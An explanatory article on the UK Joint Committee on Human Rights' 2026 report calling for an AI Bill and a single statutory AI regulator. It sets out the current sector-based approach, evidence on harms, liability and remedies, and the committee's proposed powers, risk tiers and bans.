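# The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights' case for a statutory AI regulator

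## How the UK regulates AI without an AI law

On 14 September 2026, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called on the UK government to introduce a dedicated AI Bill and set up a new, single, independent AI regulator. The committee consists of MPs and peers who examine how law and policy affect human rights. The regulator would be statutory, meaning that an Act of Parliament would create it and give it legal powers to set and enforce requirements.

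The UK has no AI Act or dedicated AI regulator. Existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields, and general laws on matters like discrimination and data protection apply to AI much as they apply to anything else.

### Five principles outside the statute book

This arrangement goes back to *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a formal statement of policy) that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government presented to Parliament in March 2023. The government chose to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In one of its examples, asking a chatbot to summarise a long article carries very different risks from asking it for medical advice, though the underlying model may be the same. On this view, a regulator that already knows a sector is the best judge of what AI should be allowed to do there.

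To keep the regulators consistent with one another, ministers gave them five principles:

- Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably and resist attack, and somebody should keep checking it for risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI, and roughly how it reaches its results.
- Fairness: a system should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's legal rights.
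- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system.
- Contestability and redress: a person whom an AI decision harms should have some way to challenge it.

Ministers decided not to put the principles into law, at least at first. They feared that rigid duties would hold back innovation and be hard to adjust as the technology changed. The principles therefore give regulators no new powers. A regulator can act on "fairness" only as far as an existing Act allows.

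In the white paper, ministers expected to make one legal change after a trial period, which was to give regulators a duty to have "due regard" to the principles. Regulators would have had to consider the principles but could have decided how much weight to give them in each case. Ministers planned to drop the idea if regulators were managing without the duty, and no government has since put it to Parliament. The government was to keep some central work, such as monitoring the framework and looking for new risks, and ministers ruled out a new AI regulator.

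They also conceded much of what critics now say. They called the existing law a "complex patchwork" and reported industry complaints that the lack of cross-sector rules was causing uncertainty. As a remedy, they proposed a set of shared principles.

In 2024 the government asked the main regulators to publish their approaches to AI by the end of April. A report by the House of Commons technology committee, quoted by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, puts the number of regulators asked at 14, while Holmes, a Conservative peer who campaigns for AI legislation, counts 13.

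According to Gilbert + Tobin, the technology committee recommended a "tightly focused" AI law in August 2023 and warned that, with an election coming, delay would mean no law before the end of 2025. The government replied that it would legislate if existing safeguards were no longer adequate and it had found targeted measures to replace them, if it lacked confidence that all companies would carry out their voluntary commitments, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. The end of 2025 has passed, and there is still no such law.

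### The laws that already apply

Four statutes do most of the work. None of them is about AI as such, and they bind different people.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it can require where AI is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Act 1998 | Public authorities, and private bodies when they carry out public functions | Respect for the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, such as privacy and a fair trial |
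| Equality Act 2010 | Employers, service providers and public bodies | No unlawful discrimination by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics, whether a person or a program makes the choice |
| UK GDPR (data protection law) | Organisations that use personal data | Fair and lawful use of the data, and safeguards for significant decisions that a machine makes alone |
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Services where users share content, search services and providers of pornography | Measures against illegal content and content harmful to children, including content that AI generates |

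The first row matters most to a human rights committee, but it leaves out most of the AI industry. When the Joint Committee on Human Rights opened its hearings, in *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), the solicitor Ravi Naik pointed out that private companies dominate the field and asked what human rights against private actors would mean. The Scottish AI Alliance says in *The case for a human rights based approach to AI governance* that public authorities increasingly outsource functions such as care or prison security to companies, and that people then find it much harder to get a remedy when something goes wrong.

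Where it applies, the Human Rights Act can restrict the use of AI. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where to deploy the cameras. A shopper cannot bring a claim under the Act against a private store that scans her face. She would have to rely on data protection law, or on equality law if the system treated her worse because of, say, her race.

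A hiring case shows how the other laws work together. Suppose a private firm buys a program to rank job applicants, and the program marks women down. A rejected applicant can sue the firm for discrimination under the Equality Act. Under the UK GDPR, she can ask what data it holds on her. If the program alone made the decision, the firm must also tell her so, let her give her view, give her access to a human who can intervene, and let her contest the result. The firm has these duties as the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system on customers, workers or citizens. The developer, which designed or trained the system, would ordinarily owe her nothing under the Equality Act.

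Data protection law reaches further up the AI supply chain, the line of organisations from data suppliers and model developers to the final deployer. A company that trains a model on personal data is itself using personal data, so it has duties of its own. But this is something of an exception. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights' press notice on its report, describes UK laws as applying to AI mainly at the point of deployment, leaving responsibility with users rather than designers.

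### The bodies involved

Several public bodies come up again and again in the argument over a new regulator:

- Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act.
- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law.
- The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces the Equality Act and promotes human rights.
- The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is where Ofcom, the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) coordinate their work on digital services and AI.
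- The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that dates from 2023, tests advanced models with the cooperation of the companies that make them.

Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 UK regulators have a remit that touches AI. Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026. The chair introduced them as bodies whose work includes AI, though none of them works on AI alone. The EHRC is not a member of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum.

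AISI is the only one of the five bodies that focuses on AI, but it is not a regulator. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), another parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, credits AISI with world-class expertise but observes that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee it access to a new model before release. According to Gilbert + Tobin, AISI told the technology committee that it would not call any particular system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

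### The bill promised in 2024

Labour came to power in July 2024 planning to legislate on AI. In the King's Speech of 17 July, in which the monarch reads out the government's programme, Keir Starmer's ministers promised to seek "the appropriate legislation to place requirements on those working to develop" the most powerful AI models (Edwards and Bond, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*). The speech named no bill, though many people had predicted one, as Davies (2024) reported for Euronews.

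The promise also covered only frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such a law might have regulated the handful of companies that train these models without affecting the hiring program described above. A witness at a parliamentary hearing in October 2025 criticised this scope, which the government had described as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and expected the bill to do little about systems already in use, such as ChatGPT. The witness had also heard a rumour that the consultation on the bill would slip into the following year.

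No government AI bill has appeared since. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not mention one, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026). Ministers instead spread AI measures across other legislation. A Police Reform Bill is to provide a legal framework for police use of facial recognition, and a Regulating for Growth Bill is to create "sandboxes", controlled settings where businesses can test new products, including AI. Neither would be a general law on AI.

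The nearest thing to a law on AI developers is an amendment the government proposed on 19 October 2026 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that its reach is much broader. She says ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and impose sanctions, because a developer whose model an energy company or data centre uses could count as a critical supplier. Her article is an opinion piece opposing the clause, and the scope of the powers will depend heavily on the secondary legislation. On either reading, the amendment deals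 with cyber security and would not help a job applicant with a discrimination complaint. The bill had not become law by 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the government would pass it.

The only bill on AI itself is a backbench bill from Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee. It would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, and that the government called a ban the wrong approach. Backbench bills seldom become law without government help.

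Ministers now want an international agreement before any domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further, arguing that domestic legislation could not slow the most advanced AI, as Corbett (2026) reports in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. The 2024 promise has not been kept and looks less likely to be kept than it did a year ago.

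### The treaty the UK has signed

The committee wants its AI Bill to give full effect to the Framework Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council, which is separate from the European Union, also produced the European Convention on Human Rights. The UK signed the Framework Convention in September 2024 but has not ratified it, as Rijo (2026) notes in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. Signing shows an intention to join, but ratification is what binds the state in international law. Even then, British courts apply a treaty's terms only so far as an Act of Parliament has given them effect.

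A state that ratifies the treaty must ensure that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting on their behalf, is consistent with human rights throughout the system's life. For other private companies, the state can either apply the treaty's obligations directly or address the risks by other suitable measures. The treaty's general principles, which include transparency, accountability, equality and privacy, overlap considerably with the five in the white paper. More concretely, states must provide accessible and effective remedies when AI violates someone's rights, and have a process for assessing and reducing risks. Activities that protect national security fall outside the treaty.

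The convention requires "one or more effective mechanisms" for oversight, which must be independent and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. A single AI regulator could meet this requirement, but in principle several existing regulators could too. The treaty therefore gives the committee an argument for stronger legal protection, but only weak support for a single regulator as the way to provide it.

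### The inquiry and the standing of its report

UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2025), the official record of the inquiry, gives the inquiry's opening date as 25 July 2025, but the committee began hearing witnesses on 2 July, when Naik appeared alongside David Leslie, a professor of ethics and technology at Queen Mary University of London. In its draft terms of reference, the committee asked how far existing law protects human rights where AI is concerned, what difference the Framework Convention would make, and what any future legislation would need to contain. It also asked whether the law should treat public and private uses of AI differently.

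The committee received over 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions. Its special adviser was Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham who works across law and computer science. The witnesses listed on the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry page, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, include executives from Google, Meta and Microsoft as well as the three regulators. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, appeared at the last public session listed, in February 2026.

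The committee agreed its report on 9 September 2026, with ten members present, and published it five days later. Rijo counts 233 paragraphs and 59 numbered findings (20 recommendations and 39 conclusions). Six of the committee's twelve current members belong to Labour, whose government it is asking for an AI Bill. Three are Conservatives, two are Liberal Democrats and one is a crossbencher (a peer without a party).

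That may give the report some political weight, but it has no legal force. The committee can summon witnesses and demand documents, but it cannot make law or require ministers to propose any. Its recommendations take effect only if the government adopts them and Parliament passes a bill. By convention, the government replies to a committee report within two months, which in this case meant by 14 November 2026, but it had not replied by early December.

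## The committee's criticism of the present arrangements

The committee accepts that many existing laws can apply to AI. Its complaint is that they do too little for the people whom AI systems harm. In chapter 4 of its report it follows a system from design through deployment to what happens after something goes wrong, and it finds weaknesses at every stage. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI can harm people without their knowing it, and one faulty system can repeat the same mistake on thousands of them.
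2. The law deals mainly with deployers. Developers are often better placed to prevent the harm, but they use contracts to pass the liability on.
3. People who suffer harm usually cannot prove what caused it. Their right to an effective remedy, meaning a real chance to get a breach of their rights put right, therefore fails in practice.
4. Putting a "human in the loop", someone who approves what the machine recommends, often adds no real check.
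5. Each law covers a particular harm or a particular sector, and nobody has the job of finding what falls between them.

If the committee is right, legal claims never create pressure for safer AI products, because most people cannot get as far as making a claim. If people knew when AI had judged them and could prove what it had done, they could sue deployers, and deployers would press their suppliers for safer products. Existing law might then work tolerably well without a new regulator.

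Most of the evidence comes from lawyers, researchers and campaigners who spoke at the committee's hearings. Parliament published the transcripts before witnesses had a chance to correct mistakes. Some witnesses work for groups that campaign against the systems they described.

### Harms that are hard to see

The Joint Committee on Human Rights describes AI systems as a "black box" because it is not clear why they produce the results they do. Kevin Fong, an anaesthetist who presents a BBC programme about AI, gave the committee a medical example. ECG machines have long suggested a diagnosis as well as tracing the heart's electrical activity. The doctor can read the same trace, and so is responsible for the diagnosis. Some AI systems give an answer without any reasoning that a doctor could check, and Fong did not know how responsibility would be divided in those cases.

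Patients may know even less about how these systems affect their care. Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about Sarah Meredith, a young woman who needed a liver transplant. A scoring program determined who was offered a liver. Meredith and her family worked out for themselves that her age counted against her so heavily that changing her other details made no difference. According to Carlo, no human oversaw the score and patients had no way to appeal.

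Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, asked whether AI differs in principle from the statistics that social scientists have always used to predict behaviour. Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE, a law reform charity, told the committee that machines make such predictions very quickly and with a "veneer of neutrality", when they are actually generalising about groups. That sounds more like a difference of degree than of kind. Carlo's examples also included simpler automated systems, such as the program that set A-level grades in 2020, so a law that defined AI narrowly could miss a simple formula that causes the same harm.

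Carlo said that the A-level program gave about 40% of students lower grades than they expected. Students all over the country got their results on the same morning, and ministers abandoned the program within days. Benefit claimants, by contrast, do not all learn of decisions about them at the same time. Carlo said that an algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had wrongly flagged 200,000 people for benefit reviews. She did not say how many people it flagged in total, so the error rate cannot be calculated from her figure.

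These claimants have little legal recourse. A claimant can appeal if the DWP cuts her benefit, but a flag only starts an inquiry, and if the inquiry clears her, there is no decision to appeal against. She also sees only her own review, so she has little reason to suspect a pattern.

Even the organisation that runs a system may not notice that it is less accurate for some groups than for others. Leslie gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights the example of a program that is right 80% of the time overall, but 98% of the time for one demographic group and 40% for another. A developer that checks only the overall figure will miss the difference.

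The committee was concerned about prisons, where it heard that AI profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and Minority Ethnic people. A program can have this effect without using ethnicity as an input. Durham Constabulary built a tool that scored people's risk of reoffending before officers decided whether to prosecute them or offer them a rehabilitation programme. Big Brother Watch found that postcode counted heavily in the score, and where people live is often related to race and income.

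If a prison's program disadvantages one ethnic group, the Equality Act makes that unlawful unless the prison can justify it as a proportionate way of meeting a legitimate aim. To bring a claim, a prisoner would need figures comparing the results by ethnic group, and only the prison service could produce them.

The committee's argument about scale is stronger. Carlo estimated from police figures that forces had scanned about 3 million faces in the first ten months of 2025. Fewer than one scan in a thousand led to a match and an arrest, as expected, since most passers-by are not wanted for anything. But if the software wrongly flagged even one face in a thousand, it would flag about 3,000 people.

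### Who answers for a faulty model

In the earlier example of the firm that buys a program to rank job applicants, the seller might have built the program on a large developer's general model that had learned from its training text to associate senior jobs with men. The rejected applicant would still sue the firm, even though it did not train the model and cannot inspect it.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that bias in a large model spreads to everything that others build on it, and that deployers cannot audit the model for that bias. He said that the UK regulates AI "only incidentally and not well", and that outside safety fields such as medicine, very few rules apply to developing, hosting, selling or buying it.

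The committee thinks large developers are far too free to pass liability on to deployers, who often have less money and are less able to spot the risk. Louise Hooper, a barrister who advises on AI and human rights, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that insurers in the United States were asking their regulators for permission to exclude widespread AI liabilities because they could not put a price on them. Developers may then have no insurance for a risk they are also shifting to their customers. If the customer is a government department, the taxpayer pays. The Law Commission (2025), which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, similarly warns that legal uncertainty can make insurance hard to get, and that people who suffer harm may then go without help or need public money to pay for it.

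In July 2026, two months before the committee reported, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached the more reassuring conclusion that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The taskforce is a group of lawyers and judges that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. After consulting on a draft, it left its core conclusions largely unchanged (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026).

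According to the taskforce, contracts will usually settle who pays. The law firm A&O Shearman explains that where no contract covers the point, the courts are likely to turn to negligence, which is carelessness by someone who owed the victim a duty of care. Depending on the facts, a company that develops a foundation model (a general model on which others build products) could owe such a duty and so could be liable.

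The emphasis on contracts partly supports the committee, because the stronger party usually writes the contract. Under English law, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence, and many other exclusions in standard terms must be reasonable. But a small employer might have to go to court to find out whether a particular clause is reasonable.

Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's view that a developer is not liable when an independent wrongdoer misuses its AI system, because the misuse breaks the chain of causation. If a man used an image generator to make fake sexual pictures of a colleague, one of the harms that most concerned the committee, she would probably have no claim against the developer on this view, even if it could easily have blocked the pictures.

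A victim of intimate image abuse can pursue the person responsible only if she can find him. Naik, who acts for such victims, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the people responsible are often offshore or hide behind a company. tèmítópé lasade-anderson, director of the charity Glitch, told the committee that sharing intimate images without consent is already a crime, but that ministers had rejected a quick and inexpensive civil process for victims.

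Developers are at greater risk of action under data protection law, which applies to them from the training stage, as William Malcolm of the ICO told the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Privacy International, a campaign group, cited an order requiring Clearview AI to delete people's data, including that of people in the UK. Clearview had scraped photographs from social media to build a face-search service for police. A developer can therefore face action for mishandling personal data before any deployer does, but it is at less risk if its model is only biased or unreliable.

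The buyer of an AI model is sometimes better placed than its developer to prevent harm. The developer can test the model for bias before anyone buys it, but may not know that a council will use it to screen housing applications. Sarah Kiden, a researcher at the University of Southampton, thought responsibility could be assigned at each phase, with the people who train a model answering for the data and buyers refusing products that do not meet their requirements. The committee's wording allows for this, because it places responsibility on those best able to prevent the harm, which will often be the developer but sometimes the council.

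### Proving what the system did

People cannot complain about the use of AI if they don't know about it. Lefley told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that in late 2025 the Home Office released evidence on software that police had used for over a year to search for faces in stored images. The software was 100 times more inaccurate for black women than for white women. The police have no duty to tell a suspect that the software flagged her, so a black woman under arrest cannot find out whether it did so by mistake.

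A person who does know about the AI still has to show that it caused the harm. Pa Edrissa Manjang's case shows how hard that can be. Manjang, a black courier for Uber Eats, lost access to the app in 2021 after problems with its facial recognition checks, which compare a courier's selfie with a stored photograph. He claimed race discrimination in an employment tribunal, with funding from the EHRC and his union. Uber said that people reviewed its checks and that automated facial verification was not the reason he lost access. Uber settled in 2024, before a full hearing, so Manjang got a payment but no tribunal ruled on whether the software had discriminated or caused the lockout.

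Few people have the backing to take a private company to court over data rights, which Naik told the Joint Committee on Human Rights can cost a seven-figure sum. Legal aid may be available for cases against public bodies, but there is little help for cases against companies. Even if Naik's firm worked for nothing, a client who lost might have to pay the other side's costs. Companies also tend to claim that their systems are trade secrets, which Naik called "often a smokescreen", since some of the models are publicly available.

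Naik and Birtwistle both cited a study in which Naik's firm, AWO, examined how much protection the law would actually give in four hypothetical cases of harmful AI. Birtwistle summarised the result for the Joint Committee on Human Rights as showing that the ways of enforcing data and human rights will not work in most cases for most people. This evidence is limited because both witnesses relied on the same study, which did not count real claims.

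Some claims do succeed. In *O'Carroll v Meta*, Naik's firm used the Data Protection Act to seek an order changing what Meta did with a user's data, and in 2025 Meta settled by agreeing to stop targeting advertising at her. Defamation law can also help. Fong described a Norwegian man whom a chatbot had falsely accused of murdering two of his children. In England he might sue for defamation, if he could afford to. The law firm Stevens & Bolton points out that anyone the law treats as the publisher of an AI's defamatory statements could be liable.

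The taskforce's work does not solve this problem. A&O Shearman expects evidence and causation to be central to AI disputes and recommends keeping good records. That is sensible advice for a company defending itself, but the person suing does not have those records.

Public bodies are easier to challenge in principle, because judicial review lets a court examine whether a decision was lawful. But according to Lefley, the 2020 South Wales case was still the only one on police facial recognition by December 2025, because of the time and cost involved. Carlo said that campaign groups on small budgets were afraid of becoming "the regulators of last resort". If charities have to enforce the law, which cases reach court will depend partly on what they can afford.

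### The human in the loop

A human reviewer should be able to address many of these worries, as in Fong's ECG example, where the doctor has the training to interpret the trace and the authority to overrule the machine. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects to reviewers who lack this training or authority, and argues that the mere presence of a human is not enough to count as meaningful involvement.

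Its objection matters because data protection law's safeguards for automated decisions, such as the right to contest them, apply only where there is no meaningful human involvement. An organisation can therefore avoid the safeguards by giving someone a real role in the decision, and it may try to do so by giving someone a nominal one, such as clicking "approve" on 200 recommendations a day. The nominal role should not count as meaningful involvement. But as Lefley pointed out to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, people have no equivalent right to know about AI where a human also takes part in the decision. Someone whose reviewer only clicks "approve" is therefore unlikely to discover that she should have had the safeguards.

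Parliament loosened the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Previously an organisation could leave a significant decision about someone entirely to a machine only if the person had agreed, it was necessary for a contract with them, or the law allowed it. The Act lets organisations rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

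Janis Wong of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, told the committee that organisations no longer need people's consent and that informing people is not enough. Hooper said that campaign groups think the Act has weakened protection.

The Act kept people's safeguards, but it allows more automated decisions, many of which the old rules prevented. It relies on people to object afterwards, which the committee thinks most people cannot do.

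Having a person involved in a workplace decision may not protect the worker. The committee heard of AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. A manager would normally then decide what to do. If the manager dismisses an employee, an employment tribunal can consider whether the employer acted reasonably, which would probably be hard to show if the manager relied only on the flag. But a warning or a loss of shifts may never reach a tribunal, and the worker may not know that software started the process. Alex Pirlot de Corbion of Privacy International said that employers in the gig economy also use algorithms to rate workers, set their pay and decide whether they get a job.

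Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK suggested to the Joint Committee on Human Rights that reviewers might defer to such software because organisations treat the probability it produces as knowledge that the person has done something wrong. That is plausible, but the committee's argument would be much stronger with figures on how often reviewers overrule the software and how often they are right to. A reviewer who agrees with the software 95% of the time may be careless, or the software may be good.

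Review can also correct a mistake without undoing the harm it caused. DWP staff presumably cleared many of the people whom the algorithm had wrongly flagged, but only after those people had been through a benefit review.

### Gaps between the laws

The committee calls the law fragmented, meaning that Parliament wrote separate laws for separate harms and sectors. Birtwistle said that no regulator was in charge of employment, recruitment, or large parts of the public sector, such as benefits and tax administration. He added that education regulators have no explicit remit over technology in schools. This slightly overstates the case, since the EHRC and the ICO can both act on discrimination or the misuse of data in any of these areas. But neither is responsible for checking whether a recruitment program chooses people well.

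Lefley's research on policing suggests that a field can have gaps despite plenty of oversight. JUSTICE found "almost too many" regulators and governance structures there. Yet the 43 territorial forces of England and Wales could each use AI in their own way, with different standards of accuracy. There was no central facility to test systems on police data, and forces often relied on sellers' claims about reliability. Each force was also writing its own policy on how to use live facial recognition while respecting human rights.

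The uncertainty can also hold back useful technology. Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the 2020 judgment had set out conditions for lawful facial recognition, but that five years later police forces were complaining that the law was too unclear for them to use the technology with confidence. The Metropolitan Police was keen to go ahead, but many other forces were much more nervous in private and felt that someone at national level should make these decisions.

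Leslie told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that one of the scandals of recent years was the failure to enforce the UK's existing laws on data protection, intellectual property and monopolies. If he is right, some apparent gaps in the law are failures to enforce it, and a new AI Act could go unenforced too.

### Repairs with and without a new regulator

Parliament could deal with several of these problems by changing the rights and duties in existing law. For example, government departments are already supposed to publish records of the algorithms they use, but Hooper said that many uses are missing from these records and wanted the requirement written into statute. Parliament could also give people a right to know when AI has helped a human make a decision about them. The ICO could enforce that right, along with a stricter test of what counts as meaningful human review.

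Leslie thought transparency was an easy place to start. Naik was less sure, because regulators and members of the public need very different information. A notice that a council uses AI would satisfy a simple transparency duty but help almost no one to challenge a decision.

Liability does not obviously require a new regulator either. Lefley compared AI to knives. The law bans the manufacture of some knives, restricts who may buy others, and punishes people who use knives to threaten or injure. Each person in the chain has duties, even though there is no knife regulator. The comparison is imperfect because a court can easily see what a knife did, while dividing up liability for AI will help only if someone can examine the system. The Law Commission has said it may take on a project about civil or criminal liability for what AI does.

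*Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* recommends a "reverse burden of proof" for victims of algorithmic discrimination, so that the organisation would have to show that it had not discriminated. The Equality Act already requires an employer to prove this once a claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination. But a job applicant who never sees how the program ranked the others may have no such facts to show. A stronger rule would help her, provided that she could afford to bring the case.

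Naik proposed an AI ombudsman to address the cost. It would be modelled on the Financial Ombudsman, which settles disputes between financial firms and their customers free of charge. This might need a new public body, but that body would deal with individual complaints and would not have to set rules for the whole industry.

Individual claims work badly, however, where a fault does a little harm to many people. Hardly any of the 200,000 benefit claimants would have found it worth suing over an unnecessary review. Only a public body with access to the DWP's system could have found the fault early and made the department fix it. Stopping a dangerous system before release would also require a public body, and no UK regulator has a general power to do this. Parliament could give these powers to a new regulator or to existing ones.

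The best argument for a new body is that no existing regulator is responsible for finding the gaps between laws. But the witnesses who described these gaps asked for less than the committee did. Birtwistle mainly recommended making those who build AI manage its risks and giving existing regulators more money and power. Lefley favoured the AI authority in Holmes's private member's bill, which would keep checking whether existing laws and regulators were sufficient. She called that a "good middle ground", since the regulators who know each sector would stay in charge of it. Such an authority could report that nobody was supervising recruitment software and leave ministers to decide who should.

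## The regulator the committee proposes

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a much stronger body than the one Lefley had in mind. Like Lefley's, its regulator would look for gaps between existing laws, but it could also write codes of practice, keep the riskiest systems off the market and penalise organisations that broke the rules. Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, asked for a single regulator "to set policy, monitor performance and with the teeth to ensure enforcement".

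The committee has recommended what a bill should do but left the drafting to the government. In outline, Parliament would sort AI systems by risk, ban some uses, require approval for others, and place duties on everyone from the developer of a model to the organisation that uses it. The regulator would run this regime day to day.

### A single, independent, statutory body

An Act would create the regulator, so ministers could not abolish it or take away its powers without Parliament's approval. AISI lacks this protection because ministers set it up inside a government department without legislation and could close it the same way.

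Independence would matter most where the government uses AI. A minister deciding whether to investigate the DWP's benefit software would have a clear reason not to. The committee's press notice does not explain how to keep the regulator independent. Ministers appoint the chairs of Ofcom and the EHRC, so letting them appoint the new regulator's chair need not rule out independence, but much would depend on who controlled its funding.

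It is less clear what the Joint Committee on Human Rights means by "single". In its report's summary, the committee complains that many regulators deal with some AI harms but "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". Coordinating other regulators is different from replacing them, so the most natural reading is that there would be one regulator for AI as such, while Ofcom, the ICO and the others would keep enforcing their own laws.

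The regulator would be the central point of contact for the public's concerns about AI. Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan. At present she has to work out whether to complain to the Financial Ombudsman about the bank, complain to the ICO about its use of her data, or go to court for discrimination. Under the committee's plan she could start with the AI regulator. If 300 people complained about the same software, the regulator would also be well placed to spot the pattern.

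The committee also wants the regulator to monitor AI harms and risks for itself, which would help it find problems that nobody has complained about. To do that well, it would need information that complainants do not have, such as a system's error rates for different groups and a list of the organisations using it.

### Codes, disclosure, penalties and withdrawal

Rijo reports that the committee prefers an Act that sets broad principles and leaves the detail to codes of practice, because a regulator can update a code faster than Parliament can amend an Act. A code on recruitment software could specify which groups a vendor must test for, how often it must test, and how large a difference in results between groups should require it to stop selling the software.

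A code's legal force depends on the Act behind it. Under the Online Safety Act, a company that follows Ofcom's codes is treated as having met the duties they cover, though it may meet them another way. A court must take the ICO's statutory codes into account where they are relevant, but breaking one is not in itself unlawful. Businesses would probably prefer the Ofcom model because they would know when they had done enough to comply.

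The regulator would make some important choices about people's rights. It is easy to put "Do not discriminate" in an Act, but the regulator would have to decide in a code how unequal a program's results can be before somebody must act. Ministers also preferred principles to detailed rules in their 2023 white paper, but the committee's principles, unlike theirs, would be law.

The regulator could also set transparency requirements. A job applicant mostly needs to be told plainly that software ranked her. Her employer needs to know which groups the vendor tested the software on, and the regulator may need the raw test results or access to the software. The committee complains that regulators cannot test AI systems before release, so it presumably wants the new regulator to have that access. However, its press notice does not list a power of inspection.

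The power to impose sanctions could change companies' behaviour more than any of this. An ordinary legal claim needs a victim who can prove that the software harmed her. A regulator could penalise a vendor for skipping the required tests even if no victim had come forward. That would address much of the committee's complaint about proof, because the regulator would only have to show that the vendor had skipped the tests.

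Rijo describes the regulator as able to pull systems off the market. It would use this power after release, when a fault came to light or a company ignored an order to fix one. A withdrawal would be easy enough to enforce against software that runs on the vendor's own computers, since the vendor could switch it off for every customer at once. If customers had downloaded the model, the regulator could stop further sales but would have to track down existing copies. Withdrawal can also do harm. A hospital that relies on a program to sort urgent scans cannot always stop using it overnight, so the regulator would need milder options, such as restricting a system to certain uses while the vendor repaired it.

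### Sorting AI by risk

The duties would increase with the risk. Rules would be light for low-risk AI, and Rijo reports that the committee's examples are planning social events, shopping and simple administrative tasks. The committee says the law should not put unjustified burdens on businesses, and these risk tiers are its main way of avoiding them.

The committee wants to classify both AI systems and AI models, which will be awkward. A recruitment program has a specific purpose, so a regulator can assess how much damage it might do if it goes wrong. But the same general model may be used to suggest a birthday menu or to summarise a benefit claimant's file. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* describes AI as a highly adaptable technology that people use in specific circumstances. On that view, most of the risk comes from the circumstances.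 Classifying models would therefore need some other test, perhaps how capable they are or how many products depend on them.

Customers can also move a system from one tier to another by changing how they use it. An office might buy a writing assistant for its letters, a very low-risk use, and a manager might then paste in 80 CVs and ask for the best ten. The vendor has changed nothing and may not know. The assistant would stay in the low-risk tier if the Act classified only products, but if the Act also classified uses, the manager would need to realise that she had taken on legal duties.

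It is unclear who would decide which uses are high-risk. Parliament could list them in the Act, as the EU's AI Act does, or the regulator could keep a list in a code. Companies could also classify their own products, with the regulator checking a sample. This would be the cheapest method, but a vendor that wanted to avoid the approval process would have a strong incentive to call its product low-risk.

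### Uses the committee would ban

The committee would ban a few uses of AI outright because it thinks they are incompatible with human rights. Rijo quotes its list as "subliminal techniques, emotional inference or inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data". Subliminal techniques influence people without their noticing. Emotional inference means guessing what people feel, for example from their faces or voices. Profiling uses data about people to predict how they will behave, and biometric data are measurements of the body, such as a face scan.

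The scope of the proposed prohibitions depends largely on what "inappropriate" means. Unlocking a phone with your face uses biometric data, but the committee presumably doesn't want to ban that. It is harder to classify the existing public-sector uses the committee cites, which include benefit fraud detection, predictive policing and the real-time identification of people in public places. The committee notes that UK law has no prohibitions like the ones it proposes, but this doesn't mean it would ban all of these uses. A police force could not tell from the list whether its facial recognition cameras would become illegal.

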